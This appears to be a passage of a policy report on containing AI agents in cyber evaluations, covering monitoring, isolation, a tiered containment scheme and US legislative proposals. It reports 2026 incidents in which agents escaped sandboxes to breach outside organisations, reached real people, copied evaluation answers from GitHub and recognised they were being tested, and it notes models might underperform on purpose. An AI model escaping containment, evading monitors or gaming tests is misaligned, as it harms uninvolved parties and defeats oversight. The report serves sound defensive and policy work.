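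The US agencies give the most advice on monitoring. They want testers to watch the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, and to keep the agent away from the monitors and their logs. They also say testers should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and assume the agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it. Testers can place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. These precautions are reasonable given what OpenAI's agents did to its monitoring tool.

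In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that the agencies' four layers leave out identity systems, which record the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. His company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the criticism has some force because the agent does not write the logs kept by the systems it logs into.

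The Australian directorate also tells testers to rehearse emergency shutdown. The US agencies want affected runs to stop automatically and similar agents to pause. They also want shutdown policies to cover the loss of a monitor as well as misbehaviour. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can have access to many connected services. Staff therefore have to revoke the agent's credentials too.

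Before restarting, testers should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, a replay would have confirmed that the known routes were closed, but only a new attack on the package server could have found the other routes.

The guidance leaves most decisions with the tester. The US agencies say senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts, and they recommend outside auditors. OpenAI's decisions may go to its internal Safety Advisory Group, which a board committee oversees. Unlike the riskiest work with microbes, a dangerous test does not need approval from anyone outside the organisation.

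### How much of the internet should an agent reach?

In October, 499 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter on containing models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), they want organisations to disconnect such models from the internet by default. If a model stays connected, they want its permissions to reflect how unpredictable its behaviour is. OpenAI similarly now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The US agencies permit access through an approved list, and AISI decides case by case.

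Each address on an approved list is another piece of software that has to withstand the agent, and OpenAI's experience counts against relying on such a list. After July the company cut most of the connections its models might use and kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services". OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened the network before it resumed training. This is one company's account of its own systems, and it omits the number of services and the severity of the flaws, but the finding fits the July breakout.

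### Does isolation hide what a model can do?

Evaluators have a serious objection to cutting the connection. An agent that can't look things up or download tools the way a human attacker would may fail a task it would manage in the real world. The developer might then release the model with weak safeguards, which could harm many more people than an escape from one test.

Isolation could also help a model recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures. The agent also inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A missing internet connection is one more clue that a model is being tested. Testers can remove some clues, such as names and old files, without connecting the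 sandbox to anything.

Testers can give the agent offline copies of much of what it would look up online. Before the run, they download software packages, manuals and lists of known flaws, then put them on a server with no outside connection. OpenAI's package server, by contrast, could fetch new packages from the internet, and the agents exploited that route. Testers will sometimes guess wrongly about what an agent needs, but they would be able to see what to add before the next run from a record of its failed requests.

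They can also simulate other people's systems. In September, AISI used simulations to show that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Conduct of this kind had reached real maintainers in July, and the simulations let AISI study it without involving any. But a convincing simulation can take months to build, as Zero Energy did.

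If a resource is impossible to copy or too expensive to simulate, a tester could allow access to one service through a gateway, but containment would then depend partly on that service's security. Wider access would need a written exception explaining which measurement depends on it and why an offline copy won't do. AISI's case-by-case rule could work this way, as long as managers sometimes refuse requests.

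There is little evidence on how much of a model's hacking ability isolated tests miss. Testers could measure this by running the same model on the same tasks with and without a connection, but none of those involved in the 2026 incidents appears to have published such a comparison. The government institutes' joint exercise did not settle the question either.

Internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is. InfoCom reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed its sandbox's limits and copied the answers to an evaluation from GitHub. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Isolation therefore removes one source of error but adds another, and nobody knows which is larger.

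AISI and Irregular found that recent models need large token budgets to show their full hacking ability. A tester who worries that a sealed sandbox understates a model's ability could give it more tokens, which costs money but puts no outsider at risk. It is unclear how far extra tokens would make up for the missing connection. For now, the evidence supports making sealed tests the default and requiring testers who want a connection to show that a particular measurement needs one.

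### An illustrative four-tier scheme

The tiers below are this reference's own illustration of how a standard could combine these measures, and no agency has proposed them. The tier depends on how many of three risk factors a test has:

- The model is highly capable, meaning that it has broken from one machine into another on a cyber range at least once. A model that nobody has tested counts as highly capable.
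- Any of its safeguards are off or reduced.
- The environment has a route to a system outside the test, even a filtered one. The tester has to assume that a route exists until a check shows otherwise.

A test with none of these factors is in tier 1, and a test with all three is in tier 4. For example, if an older, weaker model is given puzzles in a sealed sandbox with its safeguards on, the test is in tier 1. Switching off the safeguards moves it to tier 2. A test of a new model in a sealed sandbox with its safeguards off is in tier 3, which would be the usual tier for measuring the limit of a model's ability before release. Giving that model internet access moves the test to tier 4, where the default is to postpone it.

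Each tier adds to the requirements of the one before. The egress requirements above tier 1 matter only if the test has a route out.

| Requirement | Tier 1: no factors | Tier 2: one factor | Tier 3: two factors | Tier 4: three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machine, deleted after the run | Network separate from the tester's other systems | Separate hardware, with no server shared between runs | Environment built for a single run |
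| Egress | None | Approved addresses only, through a monitored gateway | Attack on the gateway by specialists before use | Staff approval of each outgoing request |
| Credentials | Only those made for the test | Expiry at the end of the run | Search for stray keys before the run | Staff on duty to revoke any that leak |
| Monitoring | Automatic review after the run | Live alerts from monitors that the agent cannot reach | Decoys outside the sandbox, and staff on call | Staff watching throughout |
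| Shutdown | Manual stop | Automatic stop on contact with an unapproved address | Automatic stop if monitoring fails; pause of similar runs; regular rehearsals | Rehearsal before each run |
| Check that the task is solvable | Target and files present and working | A known solution within scope, or a way for the agent to report that it is stuck | Repeat of the check in the final environment | Outside review of the prompt and scope |
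| Proof of isolation before the run | Automatic attempts to connect out from inside the sandbox | List of every route, with a test of each | Attack on the sandbox by people who did not build it, and by a model | Safety case that an outside reviewer has accepted |
| Records | Configuration and transcript | Network logs | Copies stored where the agent cannot change them | Copy of the whole environment |
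| Incident notice | Owners of any outside system reached, within 24 hours of discovery | As tier 1 | Report of any failed barrier to the body that oversees the standard | As tier 3 |

The standard would require a test to shut down automatically if the agent reaches an unapproved address. A failed attempt would not trigger a shutdown, because agents try to use the network so often on hard tasks that stopping each time would ruin many tests. Failed attempts should still go into the log.

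The scheme would let testers include tasks that no one has solved, provided they check that nothing is broken or missing and give the agent a legitimate way to stop. Requiring that someone had already solved every task would exclude the hardest ones, which are the most useful for finding the limit of a new model's hacking ability.

Records matter because a tester may discover a fault long after the run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", so that a customer can later find out whether its runs used a faulty set-up. Irregular has since worked on how it documents set-ups, shares evidence and rechecks environments. Reproducing an incident is a poor substitute for records, because the same model can act differently under the same conditions.

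The deadline for telling victims is the same in every tier, since the owner of a breached server needs to know however weak the model was. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after a breach, and that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have begun during those 72 days, so a standard also needs live monitoring. The US agencies add that testers should inform the owners of systems that an agent used only to reach another target, and should share timelines and transcripts with the people who have to repair the damage.

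A standard should count any case where an agent reaches a system outside its authorised scope as an incident. The US agencies' definition is narrower. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent, which excludes anything an attacker tricked it into doing. It might also exclude some of what Claude did in Irregular's environment, where it was instructed to attack a named target and attacked a real company whose web address matched.

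The scheme has weaknesses. It counts the three factors equally, although a weak model with an internet connection is probably less dangerous than a strong one behind a barrier with an undiscovered flaw. A model could also stay in a low tier by doing badly on purpose. And at tier 4, staff who have to approve thousands of requests may stop reading them.

### The 2026 incidents under the scheme

Two of the incidents at Irregular involved something worse than an open connection. InfoCom reports that Meta's Muse Spark broke into another company, and SC Media reports that an OpenAI model exploited a real website that had the same address as a fictional target. The table includes both incidents, along with a training incident at OpenAI in September.

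| Incident | Requirement that would have applied | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym agents break into Hugging Face | Attack on the package server before use; automatic stop when agents first reached the internet in May | Prevented, if the attack found the flaw or OpenAI obeyed the stop |
| Claude breaches three organisations from Irregular's environment | Attempt to connect out before the run; check that the agent could reach its simulated target | Prevented |
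| OpenAI's and Meta's models get out of Irregular's environment | Attempt to connect out before the run | Prevented |
| AISI's agents target real people | Outside review, staff approval of each request and live monitoring | Prevented if staff read the requests; otherwise shortened from three days |
| Kimi K3 copies answers from GitHub | Approved addresses only; transcript and network logs | Perhaps prevented; otherwise revealed |
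| An OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | None, because it was not a cyber evaluation | No effect unless the standard also covered training |

The Irregular cases show the value of checks most clearly. Sending a request from inside the sandbox to an outside address takes seconds, and a reply would have shown everyone that the environment was online. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude also had trouble reaching the simulated target, so checking that the task worked would have removed one reason for it to look elsewhere.

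The result for OpenAI is less certain, because prevention depended on someone attacking the package server with enough skill to find an unknown flaw. The automatic stop is a more reliable safeguard here, because it would have prevented OpenAI's on-call staff from letting the run continue in June.

The training incident happened in an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline, after the company had already reduced connections in response to the July breach. Like the spreadsheet run in May, the incident is a reason to define a standard's scope by what an agent can do and what it can reach.

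### How could anyone measure compliance?

An inspector can check some requirements on paper, including the configuration, the date of the last shutdown rehearsal and the name of the person who approved an exception. Others need a practical test. The inspector could send a harmless request from inside the sandbox to an address she controls, then see whether it arrives, how soon an alert appears and how long staff take to stop the run. These times are easy to compare. AISI's times for July, for example, would have shown slow detection and a fast stop.

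*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) compares types of sandbox on fifteen dimensions, including containment, realism, how much the tester can observe and whether someone else could repeat the test. Instead of averaging, it uses a weakest-link rule, under which the evidence supports a claim only as far as its weakest part does. Suppose a sandbox, somewhat like AISI's arrangement in July, scores 5 out of 5 on four features and 0 for egress. Its average is 4, but the agent can still get out.

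Singh and colleagues' framework would need trimming for cyber evaluations. It deals largely with robots and networked devices, so dimensions such as the realism of motors and machinery are irrelevant here. They also rightly treat realism as a merit in a test, but realism can conflict with containment. A regulator would do better to set a minimum level of containment and let testers who meet it compete on realism.

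AISI took a different approach with SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026 as the first systematic test of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. It measures breakouts from containers, which are lightweight sandboxes that share an operating system with the machine they run on. The benchmark rates agents, but a tester could also use it to compare sandboxes by running the same agent in each. That comparison would still cover only one kind of exit, and OpenAI's agents used a different one in July when they left through a network service.

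A test with no escapes is also weaker evidence of containment than it seems. Suppose an agent attacks a sandbox 1,000 times and never gets out. By a standard statistical rule, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean a 97% chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs. To be reasonably confident that the chance of any escape in those 1,200 runs was below 1%, a tester would need about 360,000 attempts without an escape. At $168 each, the cost of a Zero Energy run, those attempts would cost about $60 million. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but agents that share what they learn would succeed more often. Physical disconnection is attractive partly because it doesn't require this kind of evidence.

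The calculation applies only to the agent that made the attempts. A thousand failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would not have shown whether GPT-6 Astra would fail too. To keep its testing current, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its research systems, trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is the best available check on a new model, but it is itself a cyber evaluation and can go wrong in the same way. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US agencies advise using AI for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. In practice, the sandbox under attack should sit inside a second, disconnected one.

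A passing result should state which configuration the tester checked and which model attacked it. It should lapse when the configuration changes or a more capable model arrives. An AI developer might therefore have to repeat its checks every few months and, for some models, before the first run.

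## Which legal forms could a requirement take?

A government could recommend a containment standard, require a permit for each dangerous test, or choose something in between. The table lists seven forms, from lightest to heaviest. They can overlap. In biosafety, for example, a contract or permit can make an advisory manual compulsory.

| Legal form | What triggers it | What it costs the tester | What a breach brings |
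|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | The tester's own choice | Staff time and whatever measures it adopts | No penalty |
| Standard that courts or insurers use | A lawsuit or an application for insurance | The measures, and records to prove them | Damages, higher premiums or no cover |
| Condition of a contract or of model access | A bid for government work or a request for a model | The measures, and usually an outside check | Loss of the contract or the model |
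| Disclosure and incident reporting | A new model, a set date or an incident | Staff to write reports, and bad publicity | Fines for not reporting, but not for the escape |
| General duty backed by technical standards | Any test the law covers | The measures, or proof that others work as well | Fines, or an order to improve or stop |
| Registration or licensing of test facilities | Opening a facility | An application, inspections and a wait | Loss of the licence; prosecution for testing without one |
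| Approval of each high-risk test | Each planned test above a set level of risk | A written case and a delay every time | No permission to start; penalties for starting anyway |

Most of the detailed proposals come from the United States. None had become law by early December 2026, and any bills Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

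### Guidance, lawsuits and insurance

Guidance is the fastest form. NIST and two other US agencies published their ten practices three months after Hugging Face announced the breach. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give NIST a year after enactment to write standards for agents. But testers can follow guidance only if it is published, and the White House has kept its voluntary testing framework secret. Companies do not have to disclose whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

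Courts can give published guidance some legal weight without a new statute. A victim suing for negligence could point to a measure on an official list that the tester skipped. But lawsuits alone would put little pressure on testers, because courts often refuse to award clean-up costs, which were the main known losses of 2026.

Legislators would also have to decide whether following the standard protects a tester from lawsuits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for AI legislation on 30 November and argued that a company that obeyed the rules should still be liable for harm it caused through negligence, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is the better rule for containment. OpenAI's package server might have satisfied a requirement to limit agents to approved services, and immunity for meeting that requirement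 would have given the company less reason to look for flaws in the server.

Insurers can act before anyone is harmed, for example by requiring proof that a sandbox is closed before they sell cover. DORA already requires the people who test banks' security to carry insurance. But premiums depend on expected claims, so insurers will care little about containment if victims can't recover much. A government institute may not buy insurance at all.

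### Conditions on contracts and model access

A contract condition affects only organisations that want the contract. The Stop Rogue AI Act would leave its standards voluntary for most organisations but push companies bidding for federal work to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would cover checks on what agents do, tamper-proof logs of their actions and an up-to-date inventory of agents. The logs would help investigators after an escape. However, the bill deals with agents that an organisation puts to work, so NIST would have to read it broadly to include agents under test.

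OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would make some government purchases depend on whether the developer meets safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this condition and the blueprint's audits rely on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The objection is strong for measuring how dangerous a model is but weaker for containment, because an assessor can already check whether a sandbox has an open route to the internet.

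Governments could also require developers to make containment a condition of access to their models. A contractor or government institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it. The developer would have to withhold any version without safeguards until the tester had proved that its test environment was closed. This condition would have applied to Irregular and probably AISI. It would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI needs no one's permission to test its own models.

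### Incident reporting

The FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists "loss of control" as one kind of incident and does not include the condition in California's law that it cause death or injury. If the bill's own wording is as broad, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. It is less clear whether the company would have had to report its agents' first use of the package server to reach the internet, in May. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

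Senator Mark Warner's proposal, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines a safety incident more broadly than the FRONTIER Act does, as an event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment. This definition would plausibly cover the events of May. But reporting would be voluntary and confidential, and NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about an incident. To learn about near misses, a regulator would need both Warner's definition and mandatory reporting, as in the FRONTIER Act.

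Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October that comes closer to this combination. It would require developers to report failures of critical safeguards as well as loss of control over agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a sandbox counts as a critical safeguard, the rule would resemble NIH's draft requirement to report failed filters.

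Reporting takes testers little work and helps victims. After the breach, Ian Reynolds, who works on public policy at Hugging Face, called for standardised disclosure. But a reporting rule does not require containment, so a developer could comply without improving its sandbox.

### A general duty backed by standards

A general duty would require testers to contain their tests. Technical standards would set the details, and an agency could update them without a new act of Congress. A tester could break the law by using a weak sandbox even if no agent escaped.

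The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow a published safety framework that covers their decisions about internal use, and would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for such frameworks. Those requirements could include containment of cyber evaluations, but Trahan's summary describes no obligation to include it.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam said in August that the FRONTIER Act assumed a lot of work on containment and that he would try to add guidelines prescribing it, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The simplest amendment would add containment of tests to the subjects that every framework must cover. It would not cover contractors unless developers were also responsible for tests that others run for them.

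Cantwell's framework also relies on standards, which NIST would write for the most advanced models. They would have to address risks including agents "escaping secure testing environments". That wording describes the problem more directly than the bills do. But Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide whose example is an outside tester checking whether agents can escape. The example treats escape as a model behavior rather than a failure of containment at the test site. Standards written this way could lead to more escape tests without requiring stronger sandboxes. The aide said the penalties were undecided and could be civil or criminal.

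Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have independent verifiers judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, but the government could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophe were imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix inadequate safety practices earlier.

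Amodei's fifth principle would go further. It would let officials stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards had not kept pace with its abilities, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). For a weak sandbox, though, the obvious order is to stop the tests until the developer fixes the sandbox, while its other work continues.

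### Licences and permits

None of these proposals would license test facilities, but several would license or register evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license independent verifiers. Amodei wants mandatory tests by government agencies or authorised third parties. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and review each developer regularly.

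These schemes mainly assess whether an evaluator can judge a model, not whether it can contain one. Irregular could have measured Claude's hacking ability perfectly and still left the connection open. Governments could make containment a condition of the licence, so that an evaluator that broke it would lose the right to work. But a verifier that only reads a developer's records poses little danger, while many organisations that run dangerous tests would not need an evaluator's licence. Licensing test facilities would fit the risk better, much as US law requires anyone who holds a listed microbe to register. The burden on small testers could be heavy, especially if approval were as slow as it was for the American laboratory that waited from 2019 to 2024.

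Several proposals would also lead to more testing:

- Warner's bill would require a provider to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model, weights included, at least 21 days before release. The agency would also run a test-bed where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could see how unreleased models affect their systems.
- Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants an industry-funded body to test models for up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the scheme would start as voluntary and could then become compulsory.
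- An earlier Senate bill would set up a federal "secure testing program", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Warner's bill calls for a "secure environment" but does not specify what would make it secure. Each additional tester adds another place from which an agent might escape, so lawmakers who require more tests have a particular reason to specify how testers must contain the agents.

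Requiring approval for each high-risk test is the most demanding form, and none of these proposals includes it. The strictest of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, controls models instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September. It would ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily halt some advanced development and require companies to get government authorisation to develop qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a dangerous system off the internet, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The power to disconnect a system is the most relevant to containment, but it would not have helped at Irregular, where nobody knew the machines were online.

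The main drawback of approving tests one by one is delay. European authorities can take 90 days to approve the riskiest work with modified organisms at a site not already cleared for it. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow by about half, at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026. One approval could instead cover a series of similar tests at one site, and a law could require approval only for the most dangerous tests, such as those in tier 4 of the illustrative scheme.

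### Emergency orders

Some bills would let the government stop a model that has already become dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be technically able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers for an order, including loss of control, hidden capabilities, ten deaths and $100 million in damage. A developer could face fines of $2 million a day for lacking this ability and $20 million a day for defying an order.

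The bill was partly a response to the Hugging Face breach, yet it exempts red-team tests in controlled conditions, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym was such a test. The government's lawyers would answer that the conditions stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. Even without the exemption, an order would have come too late, because the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI's staff did not find the stolen credentials until a week later.

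The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have a higher threshold. The Commerce Secretary could suspend development or internal use of a model only after finding an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds but would require the Department of Commerce to ask a federal judge to stop the model. None of the 2026 escapes came close to causing this much harm.

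Amodei's essay proposes letting regulators act sooner than his company's draft bill would. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, policy director at the research group LawAI, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did not attempt any of what the essay describes. His claim is too strong, since the draft does include outside evaluators and incident reports, but he is right that the draft gives the government much less power to stop a model than the essay proposes.

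### Which proposals address containment

Only Subramanyam's planned language and Cantwell's framework directly address the containment of tests, and neither exists as bill text that Congress could vote on. The other proposals would affect containment only indirectly, through reports, logs, licences or shutdown powers.

| Proposal | Legal form | Status in early December 2026 | Does it address containment of tests? |
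|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reporting, audits, licensed verifiers and minimum requirements for safety frameworks | House bill, not passed | Indirectly, through internal-use rules |
| Subramanyam's containment language | Would add to the FRONTIER Act's requirements | An aim he announced in August; not in the bill as introduced | Yes |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards, with pressure on federal contractors | House bill, not passed | Indirectly, through logs and inventories |
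| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports and shutdown orders | House bill, not passed | Indirectly, and it exempts controlled red-team tests |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA access before release and voluntary incident reports | Senate bill, not passed | Indirectly, through an undefined "secure" test-bed |
| Cantwell's framework | General duty with NIST standards, audits and reports | Principles only | Yes, as a risk the standards must cover |
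| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, incident reports, registered evaluators and court orders | Private draft | Indirectly, through outside reviews |
| Amodei's five principles | Mandatory tests, authorised testers and power to block models | Essay only | Indirectly, through risk assessments for internal use |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban, authorisation to develop and disconnection orders | House and Senate proposal, not passed | Indirectly, through disconnection orders |

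*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. The election has improved the prospects of Cantwell's approach more than his, since she could again chair the Senate Commerce Committee. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US states have mostly passed modest AI rules that mirror industry practice, while stricter bills have failed. A duty to check that a sandbox is closed might count as modest, because many developers have tightened their own controls since July.

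Even a federal law that omitted containment could limit states' power to require it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. It would preserve laws that apply to everyone, which should include the nuisance law California is using against OpenAI. Another part of the package that Obernolte and Trahan drafted would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build models, including what they do before deployment. That part would probably override a state containment rule. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

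In Europe, the quickest route may be to add containment measures to the Code of Practice, since the AI Act already requires the code's most important signatories to manage serious risks. Contractors and government institutes would still not be covered. The UK government has said only that legislation on testing could eventually follow, and Australia's detailed advice remains guidance.

### Who would fall within the law

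Many AI proposals apply only to large developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and models that used at least $100 million of computing power in training. Anthropic's draft would apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. OpenAI and Anthropic easily meet either test. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and could dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI, but its research spending would bring it under Anthropic's draft.

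The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. Anyone who trains such a model has basic duties. A company must also follow a safety framework once it has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and must hire a verifier once those figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion. The earlier discussion draft used $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The change makes it harder for a company that spends heavily but sells little to avoid the framework duty.

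None of these thresholds would cover Irregular, however much it earned, because it tests models and does not train them. AISI has no AI revenue, and US law would not govern its tests in Britain. US government testers would also be hard to cover, because the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A large university can have total revenue above $500 million, so a threshold based on revenue alone would cover it but not Irregular. Few universities, however, would meet a threshold based on AI revenue or on training a frontier model.

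The alternative is to regulate the activity, as biosafety law does. A duty could apply to anyone who lets a highly capable model run commands with its safeguards off, or with a route to the outside world. The duty would depend on what the test could do, so small revenue would not exempt a start-up. The table applies three possible triggers to the kinds of tester involved in the 2026 incidents, plus a university, assuming each is in a country that has adopted the rule.

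| Tester | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Condition of access to a model | Dangerous test, whoever runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, testing its own model | Yes | No; it needs no access from anyone | Yes |
| Irregular, testing for a developer | No, unless the developer must answer for its contractor | Yes | Yes |
| AISI or another government institute | No | Yes, for models that developers supply | Yes, unless the law exempts government |
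| University, using a company's model | No | Yes, through the company's terms | Yes, if the model is highly capable |
| Small firm, using an open-weight model | No | No | Yes, if the regulator knows about the test |

The activity trigger has the widest reach, but it could cover a student who sets an agent a hacking puzzle on a laptop. Tiered requirements would help, because testing a weak model in a sealed sandbox would need little more than a virtual machine. Small testers cannot easily measure a model's capability, so a government institute could publish a list of highly capable models, as officials do with dangerous microbes, and require testers to treat an unlisted model as highly capable until someone has assessed it.

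### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's help and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer then cannot set conditions for the test, see the logs or shut the model down, so access conditions and kill switches have little effect. When Frontier Security tested Kimi, the model's Chinese developer did not choose the sandbox.

Cantwell's standards and Hassabis's tests would both cover open models. Hassabis would apply his rules to models from any country, but he exempts start-ups and academic systems. He does not explain how an American body could make Chinese developers take part. Testing the original model would help officials decide whether it belongs on a list of highly capable models, but it would not make a firm that downloaded the model seal its sandbox.

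The FRONTIER Act might reach some people who modify open models, because it counts later "substantial modification" towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A small firm that heavily retrained a very large open model could therefore count as a frontier developer. The Under Secretary has yet to write the criteria that would determine whether removing a model's refusals is a substantial enough change. Even as a frontier developer, the firm would mainly have to report critical incidents and, if it deployed the model, publish a transparency report. Someone who ran the model unchanged would not become a developer.

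For open-weight models, a containment duty has to fall on whoever runs the test. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed banning the capability itself, which it calls "environmental breakout", and licensing developers in three tiers. A ban might stop future models from being published, but it could not recall copies that people already have. A duty on testers would cover those copies, but a regulator may not learn of a test until the agent has reached another organisation's system.

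## What are the arguments for and against a binding standard?

Most people who argue about binding AI rules have said little about containment. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the US Senate to ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government. The signatories include the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states can exceed. They cite the summer's incidents but don't say how testers should contain an agent. In July, Public Citizen had complained in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) that companies were building powerful systems without legally binding standards.

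The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a more specific case than the coalition. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that new laws should concentrate on risks the incidents have already demonstrated, and should require sandboxing for tests that are likely to harm others. This case is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether AI could threaten humanity.

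### Harm to people outside the test

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. LawAI adds that Hugging Face was harmed before OpenAI had finished its internal testing. A bystander can't avoid the risk the way a customer can, by refusing to buy the product. Blanchette, in *Accidental breach*, points out that professional security testing begins with authorisation, and that a company can authorise attacks only on its own systems.

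Critics of this argument reply that consent can't be the only test. Aircraft fly over the homes of people who never agreed to the risk, and cyber evaluations benefit outsiders by warning defenders and helping developers strengthen safeguards before release. This is a good argument against demanding zero risk. But airlines have to meet binding safety rules, so the comparison supports a duty to keep the risk low.

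McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, also say that companies could have prevented the breaches with long-standing security practices, and that developers didn't notice most incidents until long afterwards because of poor monitoring. The claim about prevention is fair for the open connection at Irregular but less fair for the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server, although better monitoring would have helped there as well. To prevent incidents like AISI's, a law based on EFF's proposal would also have to cover internet access and monitoring.

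### Competition and voluntary promises

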